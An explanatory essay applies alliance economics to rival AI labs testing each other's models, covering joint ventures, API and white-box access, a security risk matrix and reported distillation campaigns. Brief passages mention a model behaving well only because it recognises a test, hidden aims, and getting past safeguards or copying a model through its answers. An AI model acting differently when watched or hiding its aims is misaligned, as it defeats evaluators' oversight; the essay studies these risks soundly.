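# Technical access controls as substitutes for shared ownership when AI labs share models

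## Why would economic theory tell rival AI labs to share through a jointly owned company?

Companies that build the most capable AI models sometimes test one another's models for dangerous behaviour. Like other research alliances between competitors, this carries the risk that a partner with enough access to help can also copy what it sees. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mostly in electronics, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals. Many of them hold that when valuable know-how is at risk, partners often do better to set up a jointly owned company than to rely on a contract. Engineers now offer another kind of protection called technical access controls. These are software or hardware that limit what a partner can see, run or take away, regardless of its intentions. Whether they can replace shared ownership depends on what shared ownership does for the partners.

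Suppose lab A is preparing to release a new model and would like a rival, lab B, to test it first. B's confidential test set contains prompts written to draw out deception or help with weapons, along with a method for grading the answers. Both labs would gain from a good test, but both would also put something at risk.

A's most valuable asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A also has reason to hide the architecture (how the network is put together) and the training methods, which took years of costly trial and error to develop. B needs to protect its test data. If A's engineers get the prompts, they can train the model to pass them, and the test set is then of little use for testing A's models or anyone else's. The results are sensitive for both labs. A bad score leaked before the launch would hurt A, and the pattern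 of B's questions shows which failures B worries about, perhaps because its own models have them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have come close to this case. In the summer of 2025 they ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). A year later they were discussing a more formal arrangement, covered in The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, lists the proposed terms as a legally binding agreement, access through an API (sending requests to the owner's servers without receiving the weights), and a promise from each side not to keep the other's data. The proposal left out unreleased models, the harder case that A and B face.

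### The hazards of an exchange

Transaction-cost economics is the theory that firms choose between contracts, joint ownership and merger according to which best limits the hazards of an exchange. It began with Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets work, and Oliver Williamson built the modern version from the 1970s on. *Transaction Cost Theory*, a 2020 review by Cuypers, Hennart, Silverman and Ertug, traces the theory to two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, which means that nobody can foresee every contingency and so nobody can write a contract that covers them all. The second is opportunism, which Williamson defined as "self-interest seeking with guile". In an alliance, this means breaking the spirit or letter of the agreement, for example by copying, shirking or misreporting.

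The theory depends on two assumptions: people can't foresee everything, and some won't keep their word. A complete contract would deal with cheats if people could foresee everything, while partners who could trust each other could sign a vague contract and work things out as they went.

Critics have long complained that the theory takes a bleak view of human nature. Hennart and Silverman answer that it requires only that a few people behave badly some of the time, and that nobody can tell in advance who or when. They also discuss a milder assumption, "bounded reliability", under which partners make promises in good faith but later break them because their priorities change. This seems more likely at AI labs. B's managers may sincerely promise to use A's model only for testing, but a year later, when a competitor is pulling ahead and half the original team has left, someone at B may open the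 old files and use the model for other work.

Early work in the field dealt mostly with the risks of specialised investment. A supplier that builds a plant to serve a single customer has nowhere else to sell, so the customer can force the price down. *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances* (Oxley, 2009, reprinted from 1997) treats such investment as one example of a wider class of contractual hazards. The one that matters most to A and B is the appropriation hazard, which is the risk that a partner uses what it learns in a collaboration for its own gain without permission or payment.

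### Why a contract gives weak protection

A and B could sign a contract under which B may use what it learns about A's model "only for the purpose of testing", but "use" is hard to define. Suppose B's testers notice that A's model can work coherently through a week-long task, something B's researchers had thought was two years away. If B, now knowing this is possible, moves forty people onto the same problem the following month, it is unclear whether it has used confidential information. A clause written to cover this case would either forbid B's staff to think about long tasks or leave the question open.

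Even a clear clause would be hard to enforce, because A cannot see what B's staff do, let alone what they think. If A did find out about a breach, it would still have to prove it in court. Economists call this verifying the breach, as distinct from observing it. Proof would be hard because B, like every leading lab, was working on similar ideas anyway and could probably produce records to show it.

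Pharmaceutical companies face this problem when they pay biotechnology firms to do research. *Contractibility and Contract Design in Strategic Alliances* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2003) draws on 584 such contracts and starts from the puzzle that these alliances are common even though the research is very hard to specify in a contract. The pharmaceutical company's main fear is that its partner will spend the money on other projects, or swap one project for another. In the AI case, B might divert access rather than money, for example if it receives the model for testing and its staff study the model for other reasons.

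Patents protect only knowledge that an inventor can write down and is willing to publish. Where the law protects knowledge poorly, firms seem to choose ownership instead. Hennart and Silverman cite a later study by Oxley, from 1999, which found that American firms in international research alliances chose more hierarchical arrangements when patent protection in the partner's country was weaker. Hierarchical governance means control through ownership and authority (boards, managers, internal audit) rather than through contract terms. A lab that keeps its training methods secret gets little help from patents wherever its partner is based, so by the same reasoning it would tend towards hierarchy.

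### From contract to merger

Economists usually place alliances on a line running from market to hierarchy. At the market end, one lab pays another a fee for a test report. In a contractual alliance, which is further along, the labs pool people and know-how under a contract alone. In an equity joint venture, which is closer still to hierarchy, the partners own a separate company together. At the far end, the labs merge under one management.

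American law has no precise definition of a joint venture. *A Note on Joint Ventures in Which Firms Contribute Complementary Inputs*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper by Silvia, lists four elements that lawyers generally look for: an agreement, a joint contribution of assets, shared profits (and usually losses), and a mutual right to control. It also shows that complementary assets alone are not enough to explain why firms form joint ventures. Without uncertainty or transaction costs, a lump-sum payment would always do as well, so partners who form a joint venture for the sake of efficiency must be dealing with some problem in the transaction.

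Hennart (1988), in *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures*, distinguishes two situations in which firms form a joint venture rather than merge. "Scale" ventures arise when each parent needs a facility that is economical only at a size too large for one owner. "Link" ventures arise when two firms each hold an asset that is hard to sell on a market but can serve another user without being used up. The other firm could otherwise get the asset only by buying the whole firm and bearing the cost of managing it. A's model and B's testing skill fit the second description fairly well. Neither lab can easily sell what the other needs, and it would make little sense for A to buy B just to get a test set.

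### The separate jobs of shared ownership

A joint venture combines several remedies, although people often speak of it as one. It helps to consider them separately because a technical control may be able to provide some of them but not others.

The best-known reason for shared ownership is that it aligns incentives. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, credit Gary Pisano's 1989 work with the point that partners who share ownership have less reason to cheat, since each bears part of the damage. Suppose partner B owns a share *s* of the venture, and that by copying something it would gain *g* and reduce the venture's value by *L*. A contractor would ignore *L*, but as a co-owner B loses *sL*, so it benefits from copying only if *g* > *sL*. With a half share, B will refrain whenever its gain is less than half the harm.

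But *L* includes only harm to the venture. If B uses what it learned to win over A's customers, the loss falls on A's own business, and the joint company's profits may not change. A company that only tests models for safety might have hardly any profits to share. This advantage of equity therefore seems small for rivals like A and B.

Shared ownership also makes monitoring easier, a point Oxley and Sampson again credit to Pisano. Joint owners must disclose more to each other than contractors do. A's directors on the venture's board could ask who had used the model, for how long and for what. Sampson (2004), in *Organizational Choice in R&D Alliances*, adds that the owners have some say over the venture's staff, including promotions and the allocation of tasks, and can punish leakage when they find it. But the board's oversight does not extend to B's own research teams, where misuse would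 do the most damage.

A joint venture also provides a way to decide matters the contract left open. Suppose that halfway through the test, B's staff suspect the model is behaving well only because it recognises a test, and they ask to look at its internal signals, which nobody had thought of when the agreement was drafted. Under a contract the labs would have to renegotiate, whereas a joint venture's board could decide. *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, by Sampson, follows Oxley's 1997 article in describing the joint board as the typical feature of such companies, and gives examples from actual agreements. The venture between SICPA Industries and Flex Products could take on a task only by unanimous vote of a committee with equal numbers from each side. The venture between Parlex and Shanghai Radio Factory appointed and paid its own general manager, so that neither parent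 controlled daily decisions. Disputes also tend to stay inside the company, partly because a thin contract gives a court little to go on.

Finally, a joint venture can own assets. Partners may contribute money, equipment and even people, and the venture keeps them until it dissolves. When Read-Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries set up a company to make disk drive parts, Sumitomo agreed not to recall the employees it had sent unless both the venture's president and the employee consented. A similar clause would help lab A a good deal, because testers who had come to know its model would stay in the joint company rather than going straight back to B's training team. The company could also own the test sets, tools and record of results that the partners produced together.

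Contracts can do each of these jobs too. In another of Sampson's examples, Ramtron and ULVAC agreed by contract to own in equal shares any invention that either made during their alliance. Hennart and Silverman cite a 2016 study by Reuer and Devarakonda, who found that some contractual alliances rely so heavily on administrative committees that they may be more hierarchical than a joint venture. Two labs could therefore use contracts for some of these jobs without sharing ownership of a company, but they could not easily use contracts to get all of them at once in a body with its own staff and its own interest in the work.

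### Doubts about joint ownership

Some economists dispute that joint ownership is a good answer. In the property-rights theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, ownership matters because it decides who may use an asset if the partners fall out. Joint control gives each partner a veto, so after a quarrel neither can use the asset. Giving one partner sole ownership increases that partner's reason to invest and leaves the other no worse off. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a joint venture is therefore never the best choice. Transaction-cost economists put more weight on the day-to-day running of the project, where a board is useful, but the objection is serious when the partners' main worry is a break-up.

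The knowledge-based view offers a different explanation for why joint ventures work. In this view, people inside one organisation share a language and routines, so they can pass on complicated know-how that would get lost between firms. Firms would therefore form a joint venture even if everybody were honest. A technical control can stop knowledge from leaving, but it cannot help lab B's testers understand lab A's model, and a strict one may well hinder them.

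Sampson tested the two explanations on 232 research alliances in telecommunications equipment. Both predict more joint ventures as the partners' technical knowledge diverges, because there is more to transfer and more to protect. Their predictions differ when the partners have almost nothing in common. Such partners need the most help communicating, but the danger of copying is small because neither can absorb what it sees. They chose joint ventures less often, which favours the transaction-cost explanation. Two leading AI labs have a great deal in common, so B could absorb almost anything it saw of A's work. But on Sampson's reasoning B would also have less left to learn, which makes the case for equity weaker than the labs' rivalry might suggest.

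A joint venture is also expensive. The partners have to negotiate it, staff it and get decisions through its board, and these costs are much the same however great the hazard of opportunism. Under a plain contract, the losses from opportunism rise with the hazard. Sampson uses *h*\* for the level of hazard at which the two costs are equal, so a contract is cheaper below it and a joint venture is cheaper above it. Using data on 464 telecommunications alliances from 1991 to 1993, with patents as the measure of success, Sampson estimated that partners whose choice suited the hazard gained on average 138% more from collaborating than those whose choice did not. The bureaucracy of an unnecessary joint venture did more harm than the opportunism a contract failed to control. The estimate infers how hazardous an alliance was from how likely similar alliances were to choose a joint venture, which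 works only if most firms choose sensibly. Still, if the result is even roughly right, partners have a lot to gain from any device that brings the hazard below *h*\* and spares them a joint company.

### Five ways to leak

Leakage is any flow of valuable knowledge to a partner beyond what the collaboration was meant to transfer. Oxley and Sampson list five kinds that a research alliance can produce. The right-hand column applies them to labs A and B.

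| Kind of leakage | What it might be when B tests A's model |
|---|---|
| Hints about strategy, or about whether an idea is feasible | Signs that A has solved a problem B had given up on |
| Benchmarking data | Scores that show, before release, how far A is ahead or behind |
| Identity of key staff | Names of the A engineers who answer B's questions, whom B could later try to hire |
| Codified knowledge | A's weights, design documents and training recipes; B's prompts and grading rules |
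| Tacit knowledge in skills and routines | The way A's staff trace a fault in training, or B's testers corner a model, picked up by working side by side |

In their view, the hints, the benchmarking data and the names of key staff are arguably unavoidable in any research alliance, at least for the technologies the paper covers. This applies to A and B, because B learns something about what the model can do from any test of it. Codified knowledge is easier to hold back, and tacit knowledge leaks less when partners divide the work and do their parts separately. The danger grows once they manufacture or sell together, because joint operations expose each firm's routines.

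Oxley and Sampson also argue that even a joint venture may not protect direct competitors enough, because each partner will use what it learns against the other in the same market. Such partners can narrow the alliance's scope, the range of activities they carry out jointly, so that each exposes less. The electronics and telecommunications alliances in Oxley and Sampson's data fit this account. Technical access controls extend the idea by letting partners keep an activity they would otherwise leave out, such as joint marketing, and restrict what each can see while doing it.

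### When a control substitutes for ownership

A technical control *substitutes* for shared ownership if strengthening the control reduces the need for ownership, and *complements* it if each makes the other more valuable. Formally, let *V*(*t*, *e*) be the value of the collaboration to the partners, where *t* is the strength of the technical control and *e* is the extent of shared ownership. The two are substitutes if strengthening the control reduces the value added by a little more ownership (∂²*V*/∂*t*∂*e* < 0), and complements if it increases that added value (∂²*V*/∂*t*∂*e* > 0).

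Reputation may substitute for shared ownership. In *Network effects in the governance of strategic alliances* (2006), Robinson and Stuart studied biotechnology firms, which are linked through earlier deals. They found that alliances involved less equity when the partners were closer together in that network and more central to it. Hennart and Silverman interpret this as an effect of reputation, since news of bad conduct travels fast among well-connected firms and partners therefore need less formal control. Scholars disagree about whether trust substitutes for formal safeguards or complements a good contract.

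Testing whether technical controls substitute for shared ownership requires measuring how demand for ownership changes when the controls improve and the danger stays the same. Labs that face greater danger may adopt both strong controls and joint companies, which can make the two look like complements. Oxley and Sampson note that partners may form a joint venture and also narrow the scope of their collaboration, even though the two perform similar functions.

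Technical controls may substitute for shared ownership in some jobs but not others. If lab B can test lab A's model without ever holding the weights, A no longer needs a board seat to make sure B hasn't copied them, so the control is a substitute for that purpose. A tamper-proof log of every request B sends is more of a complement, because it is most useful when someone has the authority to read it and act on it. Even with both controls, the labs would still need a way to resolve disagreements about whether to publish the results.

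## Has limiting what a partner can see replaced ownership or control in earlier alliances?

Companies were limiting what their partners could see long before AI labs existed, mostly by keeping parts of the work separate. For example, two electronics firms might design a chip together, then each make and sell it alone. Economists have asked whether partners who do this have less need to form a joint company or supervise each other. Their evidence comes from hardware makers in the 1990s and from software outsourcing.

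### Doing less together

Oxley and Sampson took from a commercial database all 208 research alliances that began in 1996 and included a publicly traded maker of electronics or telecommunications equipment. In 63% of them, the partners only did research together. In the other 37%, which Oxley and Sampson call broad scope, they also manufactured or marketed jointly. Only 20% of the 208 were equity joint ventures, and the rest ran on contracts.

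Many alliances stopped at research, which is a little odd because studies of product development mostly find that firms get better products to market sooner when researchers, production engineers and marketing staff work on them at the same time. Partners who cared only about speed would therefore include all three in the alliance. Oxley and Sampson attribute the narrower scope to fear of leakage, which may persist between direct competitors even in a joint venture. Such partners limit what they do together rather than abandon the alliance.

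On this argument, partners can protect themselves either by narrowing the alliance's scope or by forming a joint venture. A joint venture would let them expose more to each other, while a plain contract would be enough if they exposed little.

To test it, Oxley and Sampson estimated how the partners' characteristics affected the chance of broad scope. They used a probit, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes in which a negative coefficient means a lower probability. The coefficient for partners in the same industry was −0.513, but this is weak evidence because it was significant only at the 10% level. The coefficient for partners with headquarters in the same country, who Oxley and Sampson assume see each other as closer competitors, was −0.553, significant at 1%. The estimates give about a 60% chance of broad scope for two firms from different industries and different countries, neither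 a market leader, that want to improve an existing technology. The chance would be about 38% if the firms came from the same country but different industries, and about 40% if they shared an industry but came from different countries.

Alliances without a leading company were broader (0.439, significant at 5%), perhaps because firms that are behind will accept more exposure to catch up. Labs A and B are both leaders, so this too suggests they would keep their alliance narrow. But partners with similar patents tended to do more together (1.767, significant at 1%), especially in manufacturing, apparently because they understood each other's technology well enough to run production jointly. The average patent overlap was only 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the sample contains few pairs as close as two leading AI labs.

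### Joint factories and joint marketing

These estimates treat scope as if the partners chose it separately from the alliance's legal form. Oxley and Sampson then estimated the two choices together, using the 169 alliances with complete data. One version allows unobserved factors to affect both choices, and a second version also lets each choice influence the other.

| Effect | Estimated separately | Jointly, with shared unobserved factors | Jointly, with influence both ways |
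|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry on broad scope | −0.513 (10%) | −0.344 (not significant) | −0.999 (not significant) |
| Same country on broad scope | −0.553 (1%) | −0.571 (1%) | −0.823 (5%) |
| Broad scope on choosing a joint venture | 0.680 (1%) | 2.142 (1%) | 0.613 (5%) |
| Joint venture on choosing broad scope | not estimated | not estimated | 0.632 (5%) |

*Significance levels in brackets.*

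The industry effect is no longer significant in either joint version, but the country effect still is. The claim that competitors narrow their alliances therefore depends mainly on whether partners come from the same country. This is a rough measure of competition, since firms from the same country may sell quite different things and firms from different countries may compete for the same customers.

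The evidence for a link between scope and ownership is stronger. Partners who did more together were more likely to set up a joint venture, and having a joint venture was in turn associated with doing more together. Oxley and Sampson conclude that limiting scope and sharing ownership are substitutes, since a narrow alliance has less need of a joint venture.

When manufacturing and marketing were analyzed separately, though, the link appeared only for manufacturing. Joint manufacturing made a joint venture more likely (0.940), and a joint venture made joint manufacturing more likely (0.848), both significant at 1%. Neither effect was significant for marketing. Competitors seem to have avoided joint marketing, whatever the legal form. None of the 37 alliances that combined research with marketing but not manufacturing were between firms in the same industry, compared with 15% of the research-only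 alliances.

The marketing result is probably the best support in the data for the idea that ownership cannot protect rivals enough. If joint ventures had made joint marketing safe, competitors would probably have set some up just for marketing. A few did market together, but only in alliances that also covered manufacturing.

The manufacturing result is weaker evidence of substitution than it looks. A shared factory needs an owner even if the partners trust each other completely, because somebody has to buy the machines and employ the staff. Some of the link between manufacturing and joint ventures may therefore have little to do with leakage. This reason for ownership doesn't apply to a safety test, which needs no factory.

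Another finding is hard to reconcile with the theory. When Oxley and Sampson estimated the choice of legal form separately, partners from the same industry preferred contracts to joint ventures (−1.243, significant at 5%). If equity protects against copying, competitors should want more of it. Antitrust law might explain this preference, because the authorities tend to look harder at joint ventures than at contracts. Oxley and Sampson doubt that antitrust drives their results, because American law has treated joint research leniently since 1984 and joint production since 1993, and because they would expect antitrust concerns to affect the choice of legal form more consistently than the choice of scope. That reply works for partners from the same country but is less convincing for partners from the same industry, where the effect on legal form was stronger than the effect on scope.

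### Modular software

Oxley and Sampson could observe what firms chose but not how well those choices worked. *Does technological modularity substitute for control?* (Tiwana, 2008) examines performance in 120 alliances in which one company hired another to produce software.

Modular design divides a system into parts that connect through fixed interfaces, so a supplier can write one part knowing only its inputs and required outputs. The client can still supervise the supplier in two ways. With process control, the client specifies how the supplier should work and checks that the supplier complies. With outcome control, the client sets targets and judges the finished product.

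Tiwana found that modularity, process control and outcome control each improved performance independently. Process control made less difference in more modular projects, while outcome control mattered just as much. Modularity therefore partly replaced supervision of how the supplier worked, but it did not replace checks on what the supplier delivered. A likely reason is that a supplier can write a part with a fixed interface in many ways without disrupting the rest of the system, as long as the part works.

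In *Does interfirm modularity complement ignorance?*, Tiwana (2008) studied knowledge sharing in 209 alliances between American firms and software companies in Russia, Ireland and India. A client has to tell its supplier enough to get the right software, but the supplier might use that information in work for somebody else. A bank that orders a fraud detector, for example, would rather not explain every pattern it looks for. Tiwana found strong support for the idea that modularity lowers the need to share knowledge, so that the supplier can do the job while knowing less about the client's business.

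Both findings apply to labs A and B. If B tests A's model through a narrow interface, A has less reason to watch how B's staff work, because the interface limits what they can reach. B also needs to know less about how A built the model. But A still has to check the quality of the testing. Modularity did not replace this kind of checking in software, and it is harder to do in safety testing. A client that orders software can run the program to see whether it works, but if B reports that it found no sign of deception, A cannot easily tell whether the model is honest or B's testers gave up early.

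### The cost of too much hierarchy

A lab unsure whether a technical control is good enough might consider a joint venture safer. Sampson's study of 464 telecommunications alliances, 399 of them contracts and 65 joint ventures, suggests that this caution can reduce innovation. Sampson counted each firm's patents in the four years after its alliance began, giving more weight to those cited by later patents, and estimated what the count would have been under the other arrangement.

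| | Expected patents under a contract | Expected patents under a joint venture |
|---|---|---|
| Low hazard of opportunism | 107 | 26 |
| High hazard of opportunism | 109 | 113 |

A typical firm thus lost 81 weighted patents when it formed an unnecessary joint venture, but only 4 when it did without one that the theory recommended. With a different cutoff between low and high hazard, the losses were 75 and 13.

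The average gain of 138% mentioned earlier comes from the article's introduction, but its main results and conclusion give about 61%. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because the higher one looks like an average of the percentage gains in the four comparisons (307%, 4%, 231% and 12%), and the two low-hazard cases dominate that average.

The high-hazard row also deserves some caution. An alliance counted as high-hazard only if Sampson's model gave it at least an even chance of being a joint venture. Just 14% of the sample were joint ventures, so few alliances can have scored that high. The model classified 86% of alliances correctly, which is no better than guessing "contract" every time. Sampson adds that joint ventures may take on longer projects, whose patents would come after the four-year window.

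Still, contracts did about as well at high hazard as at low. Sampson suggests that partners may have protected themselves informally by dividing the research, with each responsible for separate stages. If so, limiting what a partner could see was already partly substituting for a joint venture. But partners in a hurry may instead have accepted the risk so they could make decisions faster. The data do not include how partners divided their tasks, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right.

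Patents also miss much of the damage an AI lab could suffer in an alliance, because they measure what a firm invents after joining, not the customers it loses when a partner copies its product. A lab whose weights leaked could keep inventing at the same rate and still lose its lead, so Sampson's figures may understate how much a partner's opportunism would harm it.

### When blocking knowledge defeats the purpose

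The knowledge-based view, developed in the 1990s by Kogut and Zander and by Conner and Prahalad, treats a joint venture as a way to move know-how rather than a defence against leakage. Sampson describes two advantages of working in one organisation besides a shared language. People can act on a colleague's knowledge before they fully understand it, and they can change plans without renegotiating a contract. In a joint testing company, an engineer from A could tell a tester from B to change a setting, and the tester would do it. Under a contract, the tester might first want a full explanation, which A might not want to give.

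If partners form joint ventures to learn from each other, a technical control is a poor replacement for shared ownership, because it also blocks that learning. Economists who take opportunism seriously recognise a similar drawback. *R&D Outsourcing and the Effectiveness of Intangible Investments* (Martinez-Noya, Garcia-Canal and Guillen) argues that when clients outsource research, their safeguards against unwanted knowledge transfer may make the supplier's investments in the relationship less effective.

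Sampson's comparison of the two explanations favoured opportunism, but the evidence was weak. Only 15 of the 232 alliances were joint ventures, and the estimated probability of a joint venture peaked at about 16%. The comparison relies on that probability being lower among partners with almost nothing in common, and this drop depends heavily on the three-quarters of alliances whose partners shared no patent class.

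*Transferring Tacit Know-How* (Eapen and Krishnan, 2019) examined why multinational companies keep transfers of hard-to-codify knowledge inside the firm. The results supported protection against opportunism as the explanation, but not the benefits of common routines. The earlier study had similar results in a different setting, so it is harder to argue that firms choose ownership mainly to communicate better.

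But although these studies explain why firms choose ownership, they don't show that firms can block knowledge without drawbacks. A firm might set up a joint venture purely for protection and then find that the engineers in it talk more easily. Sampson, following Nicolai Foss, suggests that people from separate firms might develop a common language just by working in the same place, without any change of ownership. A and B could then do without a joint company, but their staff would need the close contact that strict access controls prevent.

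How much this matters depends on the kind of test. Tiwana's result on knowledge sharing applies where the work divides cleanly. Sending a fixed set of prompts and grading the answers divides quite well, because B needs to know very little about how A trained the model. Finding out why the model behaved strangely doesn't divide well, because B's testers may need A's engineers to tell them whether a behavior came from the training data or a late adjustment.

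### From hardware makers to AI labs

None of these studies examined an API or a secure enclave (a hardware-isolated computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read). The firms also differ from AI labs. Tiwana's alliances join buyers and suppliers, who usually have less reason to fear each other than rivals do. Oxley and Sampson's sample includes rivals, but only 28 of its 208 alliances were between firms in the same industry. The firms that feared each other most may never have formed an alliance. Oxley and Sampson checked for this by adding randomly drawn pairs of firms with no alliance between them, and their results on scope still held. Even so, the evidence is weakest for the partners most like A and B.

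Their measure of scope is also coarse, as they acknowledge. It records whether partners manufactured or marketed together, but not the size of the project, the number of staff or the documents exchanged. A safety test would count as "research only" whether B received the answers to a hundred prompts or a complete copy of A's weights.

Technical access control is best seen as a finer way of narrowing an alliance's scope. Within a shared test, it can set which model lab B may query, how many times, and whether B sees anything besides the answers. If leaving out a whole activity reduces the need for a joint company, limiting what a partner sees during the activity should also reduce that need, while giving up less of the benefit. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but these studies did not test it.

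A firm that keeps its partner out of its factory can easily see that the partner's engineers are not there. It is much harder to check whether software restricts what it should, and a single flaw could expose everything the software protects. But a technical control is easier to adjust. A could let B see the model's internal signals for one week to follow up a worrying result, and then withdraw the access. Opening a joint factory for such a short time would be impractical.

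## What does access through an API protect, and what can a rival still learn?

When lab B tests lab A's model through an API, the weights stay on A's servers, so B has no copy to keep or pass on. B's software sends a prompt with a key that identifies B's account. A's servers check the key, run the model and return the answer.

Every request goes through A's machines, so A can control and monitor B's access. It can issue keys only to named members of B's staff and set them to expire when the test ends. It can limit how many prompts B sends in an hour, which slows large-scale copying. It can also log each request and check whether the pattern fits the agreed test. A therefore needs no joint board to find out who used the model and for what. If something seems wrong, A can revoke the keys at once, though this also means B can keep testing only as long as A allows it.

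Retention rules are weaker because they rely on each lab's promise to delete what it holds. B has A's answers on its computers, and A has B's prompts in its logs. The logs are a particular problem for B, because A uses them to check for misuse but they also contain a copy of B's confidential test set. An ordinary API therefore protects A's most valuable asset by technical means, while only a contract protects B's.

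### Structured access

API access is a form of structured access, in which the owner keeps the model and decides who may use it, how and for what. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's summary of the 2022 paper that introduced the term, presents it as a middle course between publishing a model for anyone to download and withholding it altogether. The main example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers could study its truthfulness and biases by sending it questions, while OpenAI set rules on its use, such as a ban on targeted political advertising, and could cut off anyone who broke them.

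Much of the case for sharing a model through an API is that the owner keeps the model and can later narrow or withdraw access. This matters because people often understand a technology's harms only once it has spread too far to recall, a problem scholars call the Collingridge dilemma.

Shevlane also wanted access to allow more than questions and answers. Researchers might send analysis code to the owner's servers and get back only the results, or study versions of the model saved earlier in training. A neutral third party might eventually decide which uses to allow. It would then do one job of a joint venture's board without the labs having to own a company together.

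### From black-box to white-box access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) divides access into three levels. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts from AI labs, testing organisations and elsewhere. Google supported the project.

With black-box access, B sees only the model's outputs and basic documentation. B can test whether the model will help with a weapon when asked, or whether a known trick gets past the safeguards. A exposes how the model behaves, including what it does well and what it refuses.

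Grey-box access adds some internal signals, which may include the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or its raw chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering). A may also let B fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on B's own data. B can then check whether the model came close to a dangerous answer, or whether extra training brings out an ability that ordinary questions miss. But A also reveals more with each query, perhaps including parts of the model's design.

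White-box access covers the weights, the architecture, the training data and the internal design documents. B can search inside the network for the cause of a strange answer and check A's account of how it trained the model, but B could also copy everything. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not recall them.

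Many safety researchers consider black-box access too little for a rigorous audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and that their assumptions bias which ones they try. Testers who can't see any of the model's design may also misjudge what caused an answer.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing, on the grounds that the method works for any kind of model, shows how the system would behave in practice and carries less risk for the owner. But the paper still treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and does not settle when testers need more.

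Experts and regulators have recently leaned towards giving evaluators deeper access. Hurel and colleagues judge that white-box access probably gives the most accurate risk assessments. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators access to internal components where appropriate. Neither position rests on a trial that compared black-box and white-box testers on the same model. Still, the case for deeper access is persuasive for some questions. Black-box access is enough to show that a model can give a dangerous answer, since one example proves it, but showing that a model has no hidden aims is much harder and probably requires examining its internals.

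### The RUSI risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access adds to various security risks. "High" means an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" means it helps but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little. In the selection below, model theft covers both taking the weights and imitating the model using its answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about A's methods to build something similar.

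| What the tester can reach | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internals, with power to change them | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

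The ratings put the risk to A's training methods fairly low, because B learns little about how A built the model by asking it questions and reading its answers. The greater dangers are that B could imitate the model or discover how to defeat its safeguards. Test results are also sensitive, because a leak would reveal the model's weaknesses to outsiders.

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they had independent evaluators in mind. A small testing organisation with no model to train has little use for a million answers. A rival lab has the chips, staff and motive to train on them, so "medium" probably understates the risk that B would imitate A's model.

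### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is the main form of appropriation that an API still allows. It means training one model on another's outputs so that the first acquires some of the second's abilities. B would collect A's answers to many prompts and train its own model to give the same answers. B could also have A's model grade the work of B's model, and use the grades as the reward in further training. Labs legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A cannot prevent distillation by withholding the answers, because B needs them for the test.

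OpenAI said in early 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large-scale automated querying to copy its models. A year later it told Congress that DeepSeek was using new methods to evade detection, according to a memo covered by Taipei Times (2026). The most detailed figures concern Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The first three rows below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and the rest from its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

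| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
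| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

These counts come from the accuser and can vary considerably with the period covered. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* gives an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot also forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and showed those customers the replies.

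Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned in a joint advisory in September 2026 that distillation is the core of how six Chinese companies develop their models. The evidence for particular accusations can be weaker. Johnson noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked one campaign to people at Moonshot. Distillation also extends beyond China, since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes attempts to copy Google's Gemini models to companies and researchers around the world.

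### How many queries a safety test needs

A simple safety test needs far fewer exchanges than Alibaba's campaign used. Suppose B has 2,000 prompts and runs each ten times because answers vary, for a total of 20,000 exchanges. At its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba's campaign would have made that many in about ten minutes. A cap of 50,000 exchanges would leave B plenty of room to test but rule out copying on anything like Alibaba's scale.

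Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, need far more queries because each step is normally a separate request. If B sets 300 tasks, runs each ten times and the model takes 100 steps per run, the test produces 300,000 exchanges, twice the number Anthropic first counted for DeepSeek. The transcripts would also be worth copying, since most of the campaigns targeted agentic work, tool use and coding. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can bring significant gains in these areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it did not say how many.

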